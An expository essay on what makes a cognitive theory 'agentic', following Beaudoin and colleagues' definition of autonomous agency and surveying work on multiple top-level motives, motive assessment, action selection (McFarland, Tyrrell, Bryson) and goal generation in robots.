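# What makes a cognitive theory agentic: the requirements of autonomous agency

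## What it means to call a theory agentic

Autonomous agency is the capacity to generate, manage and pursue one's own motives, under limited time and resources, in a world one does not fully control. Human beings have this capacity, but many theories in cognitive science concern only one part of the mind, such as vision or memory, and do not try to explain how a creature manages to be an autonomous agent. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) calls a theory more or less *agentic* depending on how specifically it deals with the requirements of autonomous agency. A requirement is something a system must be able to do, or a condition it must cope with, and a theorist states it before choosing any design.

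The remark takes up only a few lines of a paper mainly about intrusive thought (grief, infatuation, worry in bed at night). Most of the remark's content comes from the accompanying definition of autonomous agency.

Under this definition, an autonomous agent has several complex motives at once. These motives are "top-level", meaning that the agent does not hold them merely as a means to something else. For example, a nurse might want to see the patients recover, keep a child safe and finish a novel, and none of these is a step towards the others. The agent works in real time, so events continue while it thinks. It also has limited physical resources (energy, hands, a body that can be in only one place) and mental resources (attention and the capacity to plan).

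The world in the definition changes rapidly, is partly unpredictable, and is partly outside the agent's control. Unpredictability and lack of control are separate conditions, since an agent can predict the tides without being able to control them. The world is also "not necessarily friendly" to the agent's motives. This wording is usefully weak, perhaps deliberately, because it covers both a saboteur and rain at harvest time. The agent can generate and pursue its own motives, including top-level motives and ones that serve other motives. The definition requires both abilities because a system could generate motives without acting on them, or pursue only motives that someone else gave it.

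Beaudoin and colleagues call this definition theoretical and do not offer it as a report of how people use the word "agent". They compare it with the concepts of physics, where even speed gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The definition is therefore open to revision, and the fair way to judge it is by its implications.

A theory is agentic to the extent that it explains what agency requires. Whether the system it describes is an agent is a separate question, and although the word "agentic" makes the two easy to confuse, answering one settles very little about the other. A theory of human colour vision is about an autonomous agent, yet it can leave out motives, deadlines and interruptions. It is then barely agentic, though it may still be an excellent theory. A diagram of how a robot could handle competing motives is highly agentic even if nobody ever builds the robot.

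The authors rate how agentic two of their own theories are. One is the theory of perturbance, a state in which insistent motives keep disrupting or biasing a person's thinking despite efforts to stop them. They call it "quite agentic" because it starts from the requirements of autonomous agency and addresses how a whole mind could meet them. The other is the somnolent information processing theory, Beaudoin's account of how the brain controls the onset of sleep. It proposes that insistent motives delay sleep, while the loose, varied imagery typical of drifting off helps to bring it on. Beaudoin used the theory to develop a bedtime technique in which people deliberately imagine one unrelated scene after another.

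The sleep theory is less agentic than the theory of perturbance because it explains one specific function, while the theory of perturbance deals with the requirements of autonomous agency themselves. The two theories were built by the same method and draw on the same account of motives, and the sleep theory treats control of sleep as essential to autonomous agency. The scale therefore does not measure a theory's truth, its usefulness, or how much an agent needs the function it explains. Two examples are not enough to define the scale, and the paper gives no way to compare a theory that treats two requirements in depth with one that touches on all of them lightly. In such cases, the question of which theory is more agentic may have no definite answer.

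### The designer stance

Beaudoin and colleagues apply the word to theories that they call integrative and design-oriented. "Integrative" means, above all, that the theory covers motivation and feeling along with thought, as parts of one working system. "Design-oriented" refers to the designer stance, a way of explaining minds that they take from the AI researchers John McCarthy and Aaron Sloman. It has an order:

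1. Study the environment in which the system will have to operate.
2. Specify the requirements that the system must satisfy there.
3. Explore a set of possible designs that could satisfy them, and not just the first one that comes to mind.
4. Implement designs as working systems, in simulated and real environments, remembering that one design can have several implementations.
5. Compare the result of each stage with the stage before. Does the program actually match the design, and does the design actually meet the requirements?

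The researcher then repeats the process, because a failed implementation often exposes a requirement that nobody had noticed. For example, the designer of a delivery robot for a busy street might begin with the requirement that it reach the address. After seeing the first version get stuck in front of a parked van, the designer might add that the robot must be able to give up on one route while keeping the goal.

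This approach puts explaining competence, which is what a system can do across a whole range of situations, ahead of predicting behaviour. A railway company can accurately predict how many people will be on the 8.15 without knowing how a person drops a half-eaten breakfast, finds the keys and changes plan on hearing that the train is late. Researchers who take the designer stance want the second kind of knowledge. Beaudoin and colleagues repeat Power's 1979 complaint that psychology's problem is more the lack of any theory that explains the basic facts than the choice between rival theories. They propose testing a randomly chosen theory of emotion by asking whether an engineer could use it as the design for a working system that explains behaviour. If not, the theory is incomplete or wrong. They also connect psychology's replication crisis, the failure of many published findings to reappear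 when others repeat the experiments, with too narrow a concern for predicting behaviour.

The test is good at finding gaps but less good at identifying which theory is true, because several quite different designs may meet the same requirements. A program that copes with a busy street doesn't show how people do it. The paper takes a similar position, advising against jumping *prematurely* to predictions and calling for experiments to follow, guided by design-based theories.

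### Motivators, motives and goals

An architecture is a design for a whole mind, meaning the organisation of interacting mechanisms that makes up the mind or agent. Beaudoin, writing on Substack as luccogzest, compares it in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* with the architecture of a building, which concerns how the parts fit together as well as what they are made of. Similarly, two restaurant kitchens with the same staff and stoves will work very differently if waiters shout orders at any free cook in one and every order passes through the head chef in the other.

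A *motivator*, the most general term for what moves an agent, is a lasting or passing internal state that evaluates something as good or bad and tends to influence attention, goals or action. A motivator can persist while inactive, as a woman's love for her brother does while she is doing her accounts. Following the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, luccogzest sorts motivators into goals, standards and attitudes. "Keep promises" is a standard. Liking a tune is an attitude, which one can have without any goal of hearing the tune now. One kind of motivator can produce another, as when a standard of honesty produces the goal of apologising.

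A *motive*, or goal, is a motivator that specifies a state of affairs the agent is disposed to bring about, keep, hasten or prevent. For example, wanting to be across the road before a particular dog arrives is a motive, while disliking dogs is only a motivator.

*Derived goals* are goals that an agent adopts as means to another goal. In Beaudoin's example, planning a trip produces the goals of buying a ticket, packing a bag and getting to the airport. The wish to see a loved one or to escape danger does not come from the travel planning, and it is a *top-level motive* when it serves no further purpose. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) call such motives "non-derivative" in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*. Whether a goal is derived depends on its role, not its content. Somebody who studies mathematics to get a qualification has a derived goal, but if that person comes to love the subject,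 they can keep the same goal for its own sake long after the examination.

The theory distinguishes several properties that people usually lump together as a motive's "strength". *Importance* is how much it matters to the agent that the motive be satisfied. *Urgency* is how the benefits and harms of satisfying it depend on when that happens. *Insistence* is the motive's power to get or hold attention, which the mind sets by a quick and fallible estimate of its importance and urgency. *Intensity* is the motive's tendency to drive outward action. For example, someone with an important tax return due the next day, which makes it urgent too, might not think about it all afternoon but think about a mildly rude text message every ten minutes.

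"Agentic" describes a theory here, whereas in the commercial phrase "agentic AI" it describes a system and usually means that the system can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such a system may break a task into parts, call on other software, check its progress and recover from failures. Beaudoin considers these impressive achievements but classes them as work on derived goals, because the user supplies the task and the system works out what it requires. For example, an AI model that spends a day adding one feature to a program is agentic in the commercial sense, but a theory that explained only how it split the feature into steps would not be very agentic in the sense of Beaudoin and colleagues. A cat carries out no long tasks for anybody, but a theory that explained its hunger, its naps, its wariness of the dog next door and how it switches among them would have to address much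 of their definition.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than the word "agentic". In 1967 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, published a theory of how a mind that has many goals but mostly processes one thing at a time lets urgent matters interrupt it. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, applied this style of reasoning to robots. They traced emotions to interactions in which one motive, or the mechanism that generates it, disturbs processes started by other motives, and they concluded that explaining emotion requires studying the whole architecture of a mind. In *Emotions*, a post to an internet newsgroup on AI, Sloman (1990) summarized the key idea in one sentence and credited it to Simon. He wrote that agents with limited resources and many changing sources of motivation, in a complex and largely unpredictable world,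 need mechanisms that can incidentally produce emotional states. That sentence contains most of the 2020 definition, but it leaves out the unfriendly world and does not state explicitly that the agent generates its own goals. The Cognition and Affect project, which *Deep thinking at the Cognition and Affect Project* credits to Sloman and Glyn Humphreys at the University of Birmingham, started in 1991 to study the requirements of autonomous agents and the range of possible minds that could meet them. Beaudoin's 1994 doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, then provided the detailed analysis of goals that the 2020 paper builds on.

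### The robot nursemaid

The project's early work included an imaginary nursery, which Sloman first described in 1986 and which Beaudoin and Sloman later turned into a program specification. The nursery is convenient for trying out each requirement because it is simple enough to describe completely but still includes most of the difficulties.

Robot babies wander around a nursery. Fences and opaque walls separate the play areas, with gates between them and dangerous ditches around the edge. The babies can fall into a ditch, run out of battery or become ill. If too many crowd into one area, some turn into "thugs" and start hitting the others, and a thug needs time in isolation to lose the habit. The nursery has one recharge point and one infirmary, which works properly for no more than three babies at a time and cures none unless a nanny is present.

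The nursemaid is an immobile machine outside the nursery whose job is to keep as many babies as possible safe and well. It sees and acts only through robot nannies, simple machines that patrol, report problems, and carry out orders such as fetching a baby or taking it to be recharged. Most nannies can carry only one baby at a time. They can see through fences but not through walls, they cannot talk to one another, and their batteries run down too. Each report has an intensity, which is the basis for insistence. The sender computes it by a simple rule, such as increasing the intensity as a baby gets closer to a ditch.

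Much of the definition of autonomous agency applies here. The nursemaid's disposition to look after each baby is a separate motivator, and a single baby can give rise to conflicting goals. The nursemaid usually cannot plan for one goal while carrying out a complex assessment of another. Its knowledge is always incomplete, and the babies keep moving while it thinks. It is less clear whether the nursemaid can generate top-level motives. It produces new non-derivative goals as problems arise, but its designers chose the dispositions those goals come from. Beaudoin was still writing the program in 1991, so the proposal is evidence about what such an agent would need, but it does not yet demonstrate that the design works.

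Beaudoin and Sloman describe part of the nursemaid's working day. Area 2 has more than three babies in it, the threshold for violence, and a nanny reports that another baby is low on charge. The nursemaid deals with the crowding first and orders a nanny to move one baby to Area 1. It has just turned to the low battery when its background monitoring detects that a third baby, an old one, is missing. Old babies matter more, so the signal is intense and interrupts what the nursemaid is doing. The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area, plans a search in case the baby is still missing a little later, and goes back to the battery. It sends the baby with the low battery to the recharge point in Area 4 and has a different baby moved out of Area 4 to prevent crowding there. The missing baby still hasn't been found, so a nanny goes to look in the only section that nobody has been watching.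 Meanwhile, yet another baby's charge has been running low, and the nursemaid has given it no attention.

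## Several top-level motives

The robot nursemaid looks after many babies, but it may have only one top-level motive. Beaudoin and Sloman give it a separate motivator for each baby, but we could also treat every rescue and recharge as a means to one end, the well-being of as many babies as possible. Which description is right depends on how the machine works. If it stores the overall aim and uses it to work out that a certain baby needs charging, it has one top-level motive and many derived goals. If a report of low charge directly produces the goal of charging that baby, and the overall aim exists only in the designers' minds, it has many top-level motives.

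Here, an agent's motives are *independent* when it has no single goal from which all its others derive. We can test this by asking what each goal is for, then asking the same about each answer until we reach a goal that serves no other. The agent has one top-level motive if all these chains end at the same goal, and independent motives if they end at two or more. Beaudoin and Sloman hold that a person's chains end at many different goals, so nobody can explain the person's behaviour by deriving it all from one goal.

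Motives are independent only in the sense that they have no common source, so they can still affect one another. A bad back can ruin a friendship as well as a career, and a walk with a friend can provide both exercise and company.

Happiness and reproduction are often proposed as a common source of motives. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler answered the suggestion that people want friends, health and finished novels only for the pleasure these bring. He pointed out that the pleasure usually depends on already wanting the thing. A nurse who didn't care whether her patients recovered would get no pleasure from their recovery. As for reproduction, the history of a motive is separate from its place among the agent's present goals. Natural selection may well explain why cats get thirsty, but a thirsty cat does not reason from a wish for descendants that it should drink.

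### Subgoals of a single goal

Having several top-level motives is different from having one goal with many conflicting subgoals. A couple planning a wedding may have forty goals, and many of them will conflict, as when the caterer and the florist both want the hall at nine on Saturday. The couple can settle these conflicts by asking which arrangement makes for the better wedding, and if they call the wedding off, all forty goals go with it. A woman torn between her sister's wedding and a deadline at work has no shared goal by which to choose between them, and she would still have the deadline if the wedding were cancelled.

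The two cases share much of their machinery, though. In both, the agent has one body and limited attention, so it has to order its goals, and an unexpected event can make part of a plan pointless. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of a nursemaid who is trying to save a baby and discovers that it has died. She should drop the goal and the actions that served it, and she may have to reassess other goals that depended on them. To do so, she needs to know which actions serve which goals, and that might require something like an index.

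Independent motives make the index harder to use. Suppose a man sets out for the chemist's to buy cough medicine and to see a friend who works there, and then finds a full bottle in his coat pocket. He still has reason to go because he wants to see his friend, but a system that deleted every action linked to the goal of buying medicine would send him home. People often save time and effort by choosing actions that serve several purposes, so such cases must be common.

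### Why autonomy might need more than one

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, argue that having several top-level goals is part of what makes a system autonomous. Most people would call a dog intelligent but hesitate to say the same of a chess computer, though no dog can play chess. Covrigaru and Lindsay think the difference is that the computer lacks autonomy, because it doesn't have the right kind of goals. They don't attribute this lack to the computer's being predictable or obeying physical laws, since on the usual scientific view dogs obey those laws too.

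A chess program chooses among goals, such as attacking a bishop or protecting a pawn, but these are all subgoals of winning. It can't decide to do something other than play chess. Covrigaru and Lindsay conclude that a system has the kind of choice autonomy requires only if it has more than one top-level goal. The goals may be related, as long as the system could pursue them separately and none is a subgoal of another.

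Covrigaru and Lindsay add that some of the goals should be *homeostatic*, meaning that the system must keep something in a certain condition and can never finish. A mother who asks her son to do the dishes gives him an *achievable* goal, which ends when the sink is empty, while a butler who tells a new maid to always keep clean dishes in the cupboard gives her a homeostatic one. Homeostatic goals don't fit a standard definition of a goal, which Covrigaru and Lindsay adapt from the AI pioneer Allen Newell. It defines a goal as a pair, G = {s, F}, where s is the system's current state, F is the set of states that would satisfy the goal, and s is not in F. By that definition, the maid has no goal while the cupboard is full. One repair is to mark some states as borderline and have the system act whenever it reaches one, but they consider this makeshift, because living bodies change continuously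 and the definition divides everything into separate steps.

The case rests on intuition, since Covrigaru and Lindsay write that autonomy is in the eye of the beholder but report no survey of what beholders think. Their argument about choice also supports less than it may seem to. A chess program with a second top-level goal of saving electricity would have two goals to choose between, but few people would think it much closer to a dog. Covrigaru and Lindsay would probably agree, since they list ten characteristics that add to the impression of autonomy, including selective attention and the ability to survive in varied conditions. Their argument does establish that skill at managing subgoals, however great, doesn't include choosing between top-level goals.

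### Assessing a motive

An agent with several goals has to compare them. Beaudoin and Sloman propose assessing four things about each goal, usually relative to the other goals competing at the time.

A goal has *non-derivative* **importance** if it matters for its own sake, as someone's moral principles or affection for a brother might. It has *derivative* importance if it matters as a means to something else, and this importance depends partly on the alternatives. For example, catching the 9.40 bus to a vital hospital appointment matters very little if another bus follows five minutes later.

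**Urgency** can be terminal or gradual. *Terminal* urgency is the time left before it is too late to satisfy the motive at all. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a terminal urgency of fifteen minutes. *Gradual* urgency applies to goals that the agent can achieve more or less well, such as handing in an essay that loses five points for each day it is late. Urgency does not always rise with delay and can fall and rise again with the seasons. A gardener who misses the spring sowing may do better to wait until the next spring than to sow in November. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish urgency from risk that grows with time. The longer a bicycle stands unlocked, the more likely someone is to steal it, but the theft itself happens all at once.

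**Cost** covers the internal and external resources a goal would take, including planning time and the other goals the agent would have to give up. A person may drop the idea of learning the cello after thinking for ten seconds about the practice. Beaudoin and Sloman contrast this with Prolog, a programming language that tries to satisfy goals in the order it meets them. Without an extra layer of control, Prolog cannot skip a goal because it looks too hard.

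**Opportunity** is a situation in which a goal becomes easier to achieve. Suppose somebody has meant for months to return a neighbour's ladder and meets the neighbour in the drive with an empty van. Now is a good time to return it because doing so is easier, even though the goal is no more important or urgent than it was that morning.

An agent seldom works through all four. When time is short, it uses rules of thumb, and may put one goal first just because it notices that the goal is very urgent. These rules are separate from the even quicker estimate on which insistence is based.

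### Can an agent put its motives in order?

Psychologists often assume that these assessments end in numbers, so that every motive has a strength and the strongest wins. Beaudoin and Sloman's first objection is that people act on information that isn't numerical. They imagine a committee member who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination and who opposes or tries to amend any proposal he sees involves it. They acknowledge that one could represent his norm by an infinite number, but nothing requires it. It would also be a poor representation, since a slightly discriminatory proposal and a grossly discriminatory one would both be rated minus infinity, though he could presumably tell them apart.

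Their larger claim is that people's motives often have only a *partial ordering*. In a total ordering, any two items either tie or have one above the other. In a partial ordering, some pairs have no ranking. For example, if all that matters in a flat is rent and size, a flat that is both cheaper and larger than another ranks above it, but a cheaper, smaller flat has no place relative to a dearer, larger one until somebody decides how much a square metre is worth. The argument goes as follows:

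1. A person's goals answer to independent standards. Going for a run does well by the standard of keeping healthy, and going to a friend's birthday dinner does well by the standard of keeping up good relations with people.
2. Perhaps each standard can give its goals a number, d1 for health and d2 for relationships. Beaudoin and Sloman allow this for the sake of argument.
3. No common interval scale of goodness joins the two standards, so nothing settles how d1 compares with d2. (An interval scale is one on which differences mean something, like degrees Celsius.)
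4. A common scale would make preferences *transitive*: anybody who ranked A above B and B above C would rank A above C, because numbers behave that way.
5. Human preferences are not transitive.

The claims about transitivity are meant to support the view that there is no common scale. The partial ordering is then supposed to follow from the lack of a common scale and the independence of the standards.

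Beaudoin and Sloman offer no evidence for their claim about human preferences beyond calling the alternative contrary to the facts. Amos Tversky (1969) reported some in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell by 25 cents each time the chance of winning rose by one in twenty-four. Some participants chose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, where the chances looked much the same, but the better chance between gambles at opposite ends of the series, so their preferences formed a circle. However, Tversky had selected participants who seemed likely to do this. When Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) reanalysed such experiments in *Transitivity of Preferences*, they found most of the data compatible with preferences that are transitive at any one moment but vary between moments. Premise 5 therefore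 looks less well supported than Beaudoin and Sloman suggest.

The argument also has a logical gap, because circular preferences would refute the proposed partial ordering as well as the common scale. A partial ordering is transitive too, so a person who really preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not have one.

A better case for the conclusion is someone who can't rank the run against the dinner. Suppose the rain stops, which makes the run a little better. If the two had been exactly equal, the run should now rank higher, yet the person may still be unable to rank them. This fits a partial ordering but not a precise common scale. It doesn't quite prove the point, because the two options may have values on a common scale that the person measures poorly. Someone holding two heavy parcels may be unable to say which is heavier, even after somebody adds a coin to one, though both have weights.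 An engineer can leave open whether such values exist, because an agent that can't detect which goal is better needs some way to act without knowing, whether or not there is an answer.

### One utility function

Decision theory seems to offer a reply. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of u. Any function v = a·u + b (with a greater than 0) describes the same preferences, but u is otherwise unique, so it provides the common interval scale that Beaudoin and Sloman deny.

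But one of the axioms is that the person can rank any two outcomes, and that these rankings are transitive. The theorem assumes that preferences have this structure, so it can't settle the dispute, which was over whether human preferences do.

Money-pump arguments try to show that an agent *ought* to have a complete ranking of its options, without cycles. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Holding a cup of tea, he pays a penny to exchange it for cocoa, another to exchange the cocoa for coffee, and a third to get the tea back. He has lost three pennies for nothing, and the trader can begin again. This is a real drawback of circular preferences, but it is little evidence of how common they are. The argument is also weaker against gaps, where an agent cannot rank two options. A person who cannot rank dinner against a run might swap a run in dry weather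 for the dinner, then the dinner for a run in the rain, ending up worse off. But she can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up, which doesn't require her to decide how the run compares with the dinner.

Even if an agent's choices satisfy every axiom, the single utility function that describes its behaviour may or may not *produce* that behaviour. Such a description can be uninformative, because any sequence of actions maximises the function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to all others. The useful question for the theory of agency is whether some mechanism inside the agent computes a single value and uses it to select actions.

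There is some evidence that brains compare options in a common currency, at least for some decisions. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded from neurons in monkeys choosing between different amounts of different juices. Some of the neurons tracked the value that a monkey's choices implied, whichever juice was on offer. However, choosing between two drinks is very different from choosing between health and friendship, and a common currency doesn't imply a common goal. For example, a shopper can buy bread and flowers with the same money without wanting either for the sake of the other, or for the sake of the money.

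Designers have built the mechanism into some artificial agents. *Towards Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2011) describes an agent called ME that moves around a simulated world of places and roads. At each step, ME simulates sequences of actions, adds up the expected reward from the actions and the resulting states, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. The reward for drinking is four times ME's thirst level, and the reward for answering a user's yes-or-no question is 10. If no other rewards were involved, ME would answer the question first at a thirst level of 2, when drinking is worth 8, and drink first at a level of 3, when drinking is worth 12.

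Liu and Schubert say that such an agent pursues goals for what they add to the total, not for their own sake, which would give ME one top-level motive. But the total has separate sources, and deleting the reward for answering questions would not change the reward for drinking. ME's motives therefore seem better described as independent in origin and comparable in value. If so, an agent can have independent motives and still weigh them on a common scale, so Beaudoin and Sloman's claim of independence does not depend on their claim against such a scale.

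Liu and Schubert also made a single-minded version of ME by raising the rewards connected with one consumption goal and setting most of the others to zero. It missed opportunities along the way, and its net utility fell sharply. Some loss was inevitable if the score still included the rewards it had stopped seeking, but the missed opportunities show how an agent can lose utility by ignoring everything except a single goal.

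*Reward Is Enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposed that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment is sufficient to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to keep itself fed would need to see well, remember where it buried its nuts and plan for winter. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) replied that many problems have several objectives, and that an agent does better to keep a separate value for each. Combining the objectives into one number fixes their relative weights in advance, whereas an agent that keeps them separate can adjust when priorities change without relearning everything.

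The squirrel shows how one motive could produce many *abilities*, but having many abilities is different from having many motives. Reward is also only one kind of goal. Maes's *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* also lists end states that an agent tries to reach and internal needs that it must keep within viable limits.

### Food and water

The simplest case of two such needs is an animal that must eat and drink, with food in one place and water in another. Water cannot replace food, so a single currency fits the case badly. Kay and Adler (2003), in *Optimal tempo and defence for consumers of multiple resources*, point out that ecological models of behaviour usually assume a single currency. They model animals that need fuel for activity and a different food for growth.

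David McFarland and Emmet Spier studied a simple rule for the two-resource problem in 1997. The animal multiplies its deficit in each resource by that resource's availability, then pursues the resource with the larger product. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

An animal has a food deficit of 5 and a water deficit of 6. It can tell that there is food some way off (availability 0.4) and water rather nearer (0.5). The tendency to eat is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 and the tendency to drink is 6 × 0.5 = 3.0, so the animal heads for the water. On the way it comes to a berry bush, which raises the availability of food to 0.9 and the tendency to eat to 4.5, so it stops. Each mouthful reduces the food deficit by 1. After two mouthfuls the tendency to eat is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, which is below 3.0, and the animal walks on. This opportunism is useful because it saves a separate trip, the delay is short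 and the thirst isn't yet dangerous. But multiplying deficit by availability doesn't account for how close the animal is to a fatal limit. If the animal dies at a water deficit of 10 and is already at 9, with water far away (0.3) and a food deficit of 4, it still goes to the berries, since 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 is greater than 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.

The same rule can also make an animal *dither*, which means switching so often that it gets little done. Let the food and the water be four steps apart. Each step adds 0.25 to both deficits, each mouthful or drink takes 1 off, and a tie leaves the animal doing what it was doing. Now suppose that the animal knows where both resources are and treats both as fully available wherever it stands, so that only the deficits count:

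| Moment | Food deficit | Water deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at the food | 7 | 6 |
| Leaves after two mouthfuls | 5 | 6 |
| Arrives at the water | 6 | 7 |
| Leaves after two drinks | 6 | 5 |
| Arrives back at the food | 7 | 6 |

The animal walks back and forth forever and never gets less hungry or thirsty. This stops if distance lowers availability, say to 0.5 for the resource at the other end. The animal then eats until its food deficit is 2, arrives at the water with a food deficit of 3 and a water deficit of 7, and drinks until its water deficit is 1. Lowering availability with distance happens to account for the losses from switching, which the animal previously made no allowance for.

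### Tyrrell's comparison

Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, tested rules like these on a much harder problem. *Action selection* means choosing what to do next at each moment. Tyrrell simulated a world of 25 by 25 squares containing a male animal with thirteen problems. These included finding food and water, keeping clean and at the right temperature, watching for predators and escaping them, returning to its den by night, avoiding getting lost, and finding mates. Its senses made mistakes, its memory of places faded, and its movements sometimes failed. It could live for at most ten days of 500 time steps each. The score was the number of times it mated before it died.

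He compared five schemes:

- In the **drives** scheme, every need has a strength, the strongest wins, and the animal does whatever suits that need alone.
- **Lorenz's** scheme, after the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, treats each need as a tank that fills over time. Pressure from the tank combines with outside stimuli to release behaviour.
- In a **hierarchical decision structure**, the animal selects a need, then a way of meeting it, then an action, with one winner at every level.
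- Maes had designed a **spreading-activation network**, in which possible actions excite and inhibit one another until one is strong enough to happen.
- A **free-flow hierarchy**, which Tyrrell developed from a robot design by Rosenblatt and Payton, lets every need register its preferences for and against every action, and makes no choice until the level of actions.

Tyrrell compares the two hierarchies with two ways of running a cabinet. A prime minister could decide which department has the most at stake and adopt the policy that suits it best, or could hear what every department thinks of every policy and adopt the one with the most support overall. Only the second method can find a compromise, such as walking west, toward food and away from a dangerous place.

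He programmed each scheme, watched it in action, repaired gross faults where he could do so without changing its basic design, and spent about equal time tuning each one. Then he ran each about 1,650 times in the standard world and about as often in three altered versions, to check that the results did not depend on how he had modelled perception, navigation or movement. These were the average numbers of matings:

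| Scheme | Standard world | Altered perception | Altered navigation | Altered movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flow hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Spreading activation | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

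In Tyrrell's first version of the drives scheme, thirst depended only on the water deficit, and the animal walked past good food and water, dithered, and left courtships unfinished. Tyrrell then used the deficit plus the product of deficit and stimulus. This sum is zero for an animal that has drunk its fill, high for a parched one in a desert, and higher still for a parched one beside a pond. The product alone would be zero whenever no water was in sight, even for an animal about to die of thirst. Simply adding deficit and stimulus would make an animal that had drunk its fill still want to drink whenever it stood beside a pond.

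Lorenz's tanks failed for a different reason. An animal that had not met a mate for a long time built up so much pressure to reproduce that this need overrode even the need to escape predators. Tyrrell capped the tanks' levels but could not make them match the animal's real needs. Lorenz had designed the tanks partly to explain *vacuum activity*, in which a long-frustrated animal performs a behaviour with nothing to prompt it. Humphrys, who has also studied competition between motives, agrees with Tyrrell that vacuum activity is a flaw in a scheme for choosing actions, because control should switch for a reason.

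The top three schemes scored far higher than the bottom two, but the order within the top three is less certain. The free-flow hierarchy's lead over the other two is clear on average, but with altered perception it beat the hierarchical decision structure by only 0.13 matings, about the size of the statistical error in the difference. Tyrrell treats small differences as weak evidence. He also improved the free-flow hierarchy more than a neutral evaluator would have. His plainest version of it scored zero because it did not favour eating food on the spot over setting off to look for more. It came first only after he added penalties for delay and uncertainty and a new rule for combining preferences.

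Bryson, in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, later overturned the result in the same simulated world, where her scheme outperformed the free-flow hierarchy. It concentrates on one need at a time, following short sequences of actions and ignoring much of what is going on. She too was testing her own design, but her result suggests that weighing every need against every action adds more complexity than the compromises justify. Her scheme doesn't neglect the other needs altogether, because on every cycle it returns to the top level and checks whether one with higher priority needs attention.

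The experiments also bear on the dispute about a single scale. Tyrrell scored every animal by one number, but the animals in his world responded to thirst, fear, dirt and cold. None calculated how many matings an action would bring, and he argues that none could have done so exactly. The free-flow hierarchy combined these separate needs into one number for each possible action, and this worked well with weights that Tyrrell had adjusted by hand. So thirteen independent needs can share a scale for choosing actions. Bryson's scheme did better using an order of priority and a set of triggers, without calculating the value of water relative to mating.

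## Goals of the agent's own

Tyrrell's simulated animal looked for water because Tyrrell had built thirst into it, and his experiment measured how well the animal chose among needs it already had. As Beaudoin and colleagues define it, autonomous agency also requires the agent to generate goals, including top-level ones.

Suppose a household robot is told to clean the sitting room. If it vacuums the carpet, it is pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. If it adopts the goal of moving a chair that is in the way, it has derived a subgoal. Now suppose the robot detects that the cat's water bowl is empty and adopts the goal of filling it, though nobody has mentioned the cat and filling the bowl doesn't help clean the room. The robot may have generated a top-level motive, or it may be serving another goal it already had.

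luccogzest regards the gap between systems that only pursue goals from outside and systems that generate and manage their own top-level motives as one of the most important discontinuities among possible minds. He also thinks that cognitive science, and not just AI, has paid surprisingly little attention to where goals come from.

### From drives to goals

Nick Hawes similarly complains in *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (2011) that far more researchers have studied how a machine can achieve its goals than how and why it should generate them. He starts from a scenario about a futuristic household robot and divides motivation into three problems.

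1. *Encoding drives.* The designer has to represent the system's needs in some form. A household robot might need a charged battery and a clean house. The first could be a number that rises as the battery runs down, and the second could be a rule that the floors should be free of dirt.
2. *Generating goals.* A drive doesn't tell the robot what to do. A generator has to combine it with the current state of the world to produce a particular goal. The drive for a clean house and a muddy footprint in the hall produce the goal of mopping the hall. The same drive and a pile of plates produce a different goal, and the footprint without the drive produces none.
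3. *Selecting goals.* The robot now has more goals than it can act on, so it must settle which of them to pursue.

The division helps locate faults. If the plates are still dirty in the morning, the robot may have no drive for cleanliness, it may have the drive but no generator that responds to plates, or it may have generated the goal and put recharging first. All three faults leave the kitchen looking the same, but each needs a different repair.

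A robot of this kind can also run out of goals. On an empty beach, generators that respond only to plates, laundry and muddy floors would produce no goals, even if the robot's drives were as strong as ever.

Hanheide, Hawes and colleagues (2010) compared a robot system with and without a framework for generating and managing goals. They concluded that the framework made goal-directed behaviour more robust in a changing and unpredictable environment, and simplified the problems left for the robot's other mechanisms. This is a good engineering reason to treat goal generation as a separate job, but it doesn't establish whether any of the robot's goals were top-level.

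Where the designer puts the goal generators can affect when an agent forms a goal. In *Motivations for MADbot*, Coddington describes a Mars rover that generates goals as its drives change, while it is planning and acting. She models the drives and generators either as separate from the planner or as implicit in the planner's model of its world. If a charged battery is only a condition in that model, recharging will tend to appear as a step in some other plan. A separate mechanism that monitors the battery could produce the goal of recharging even when the rover has no other plan.

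### Greed and robbing a bank

*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) distinguishes an agent's *motivations* from its goals. Greed is a motivation rather than a goal because it doesn't specify a state of affairs to achieve. If the agent's other motivations permit, greed may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, which does specify one. Greed is then the reason for the robbery. In the terms used earlier, greed is a motivator but not a motive.

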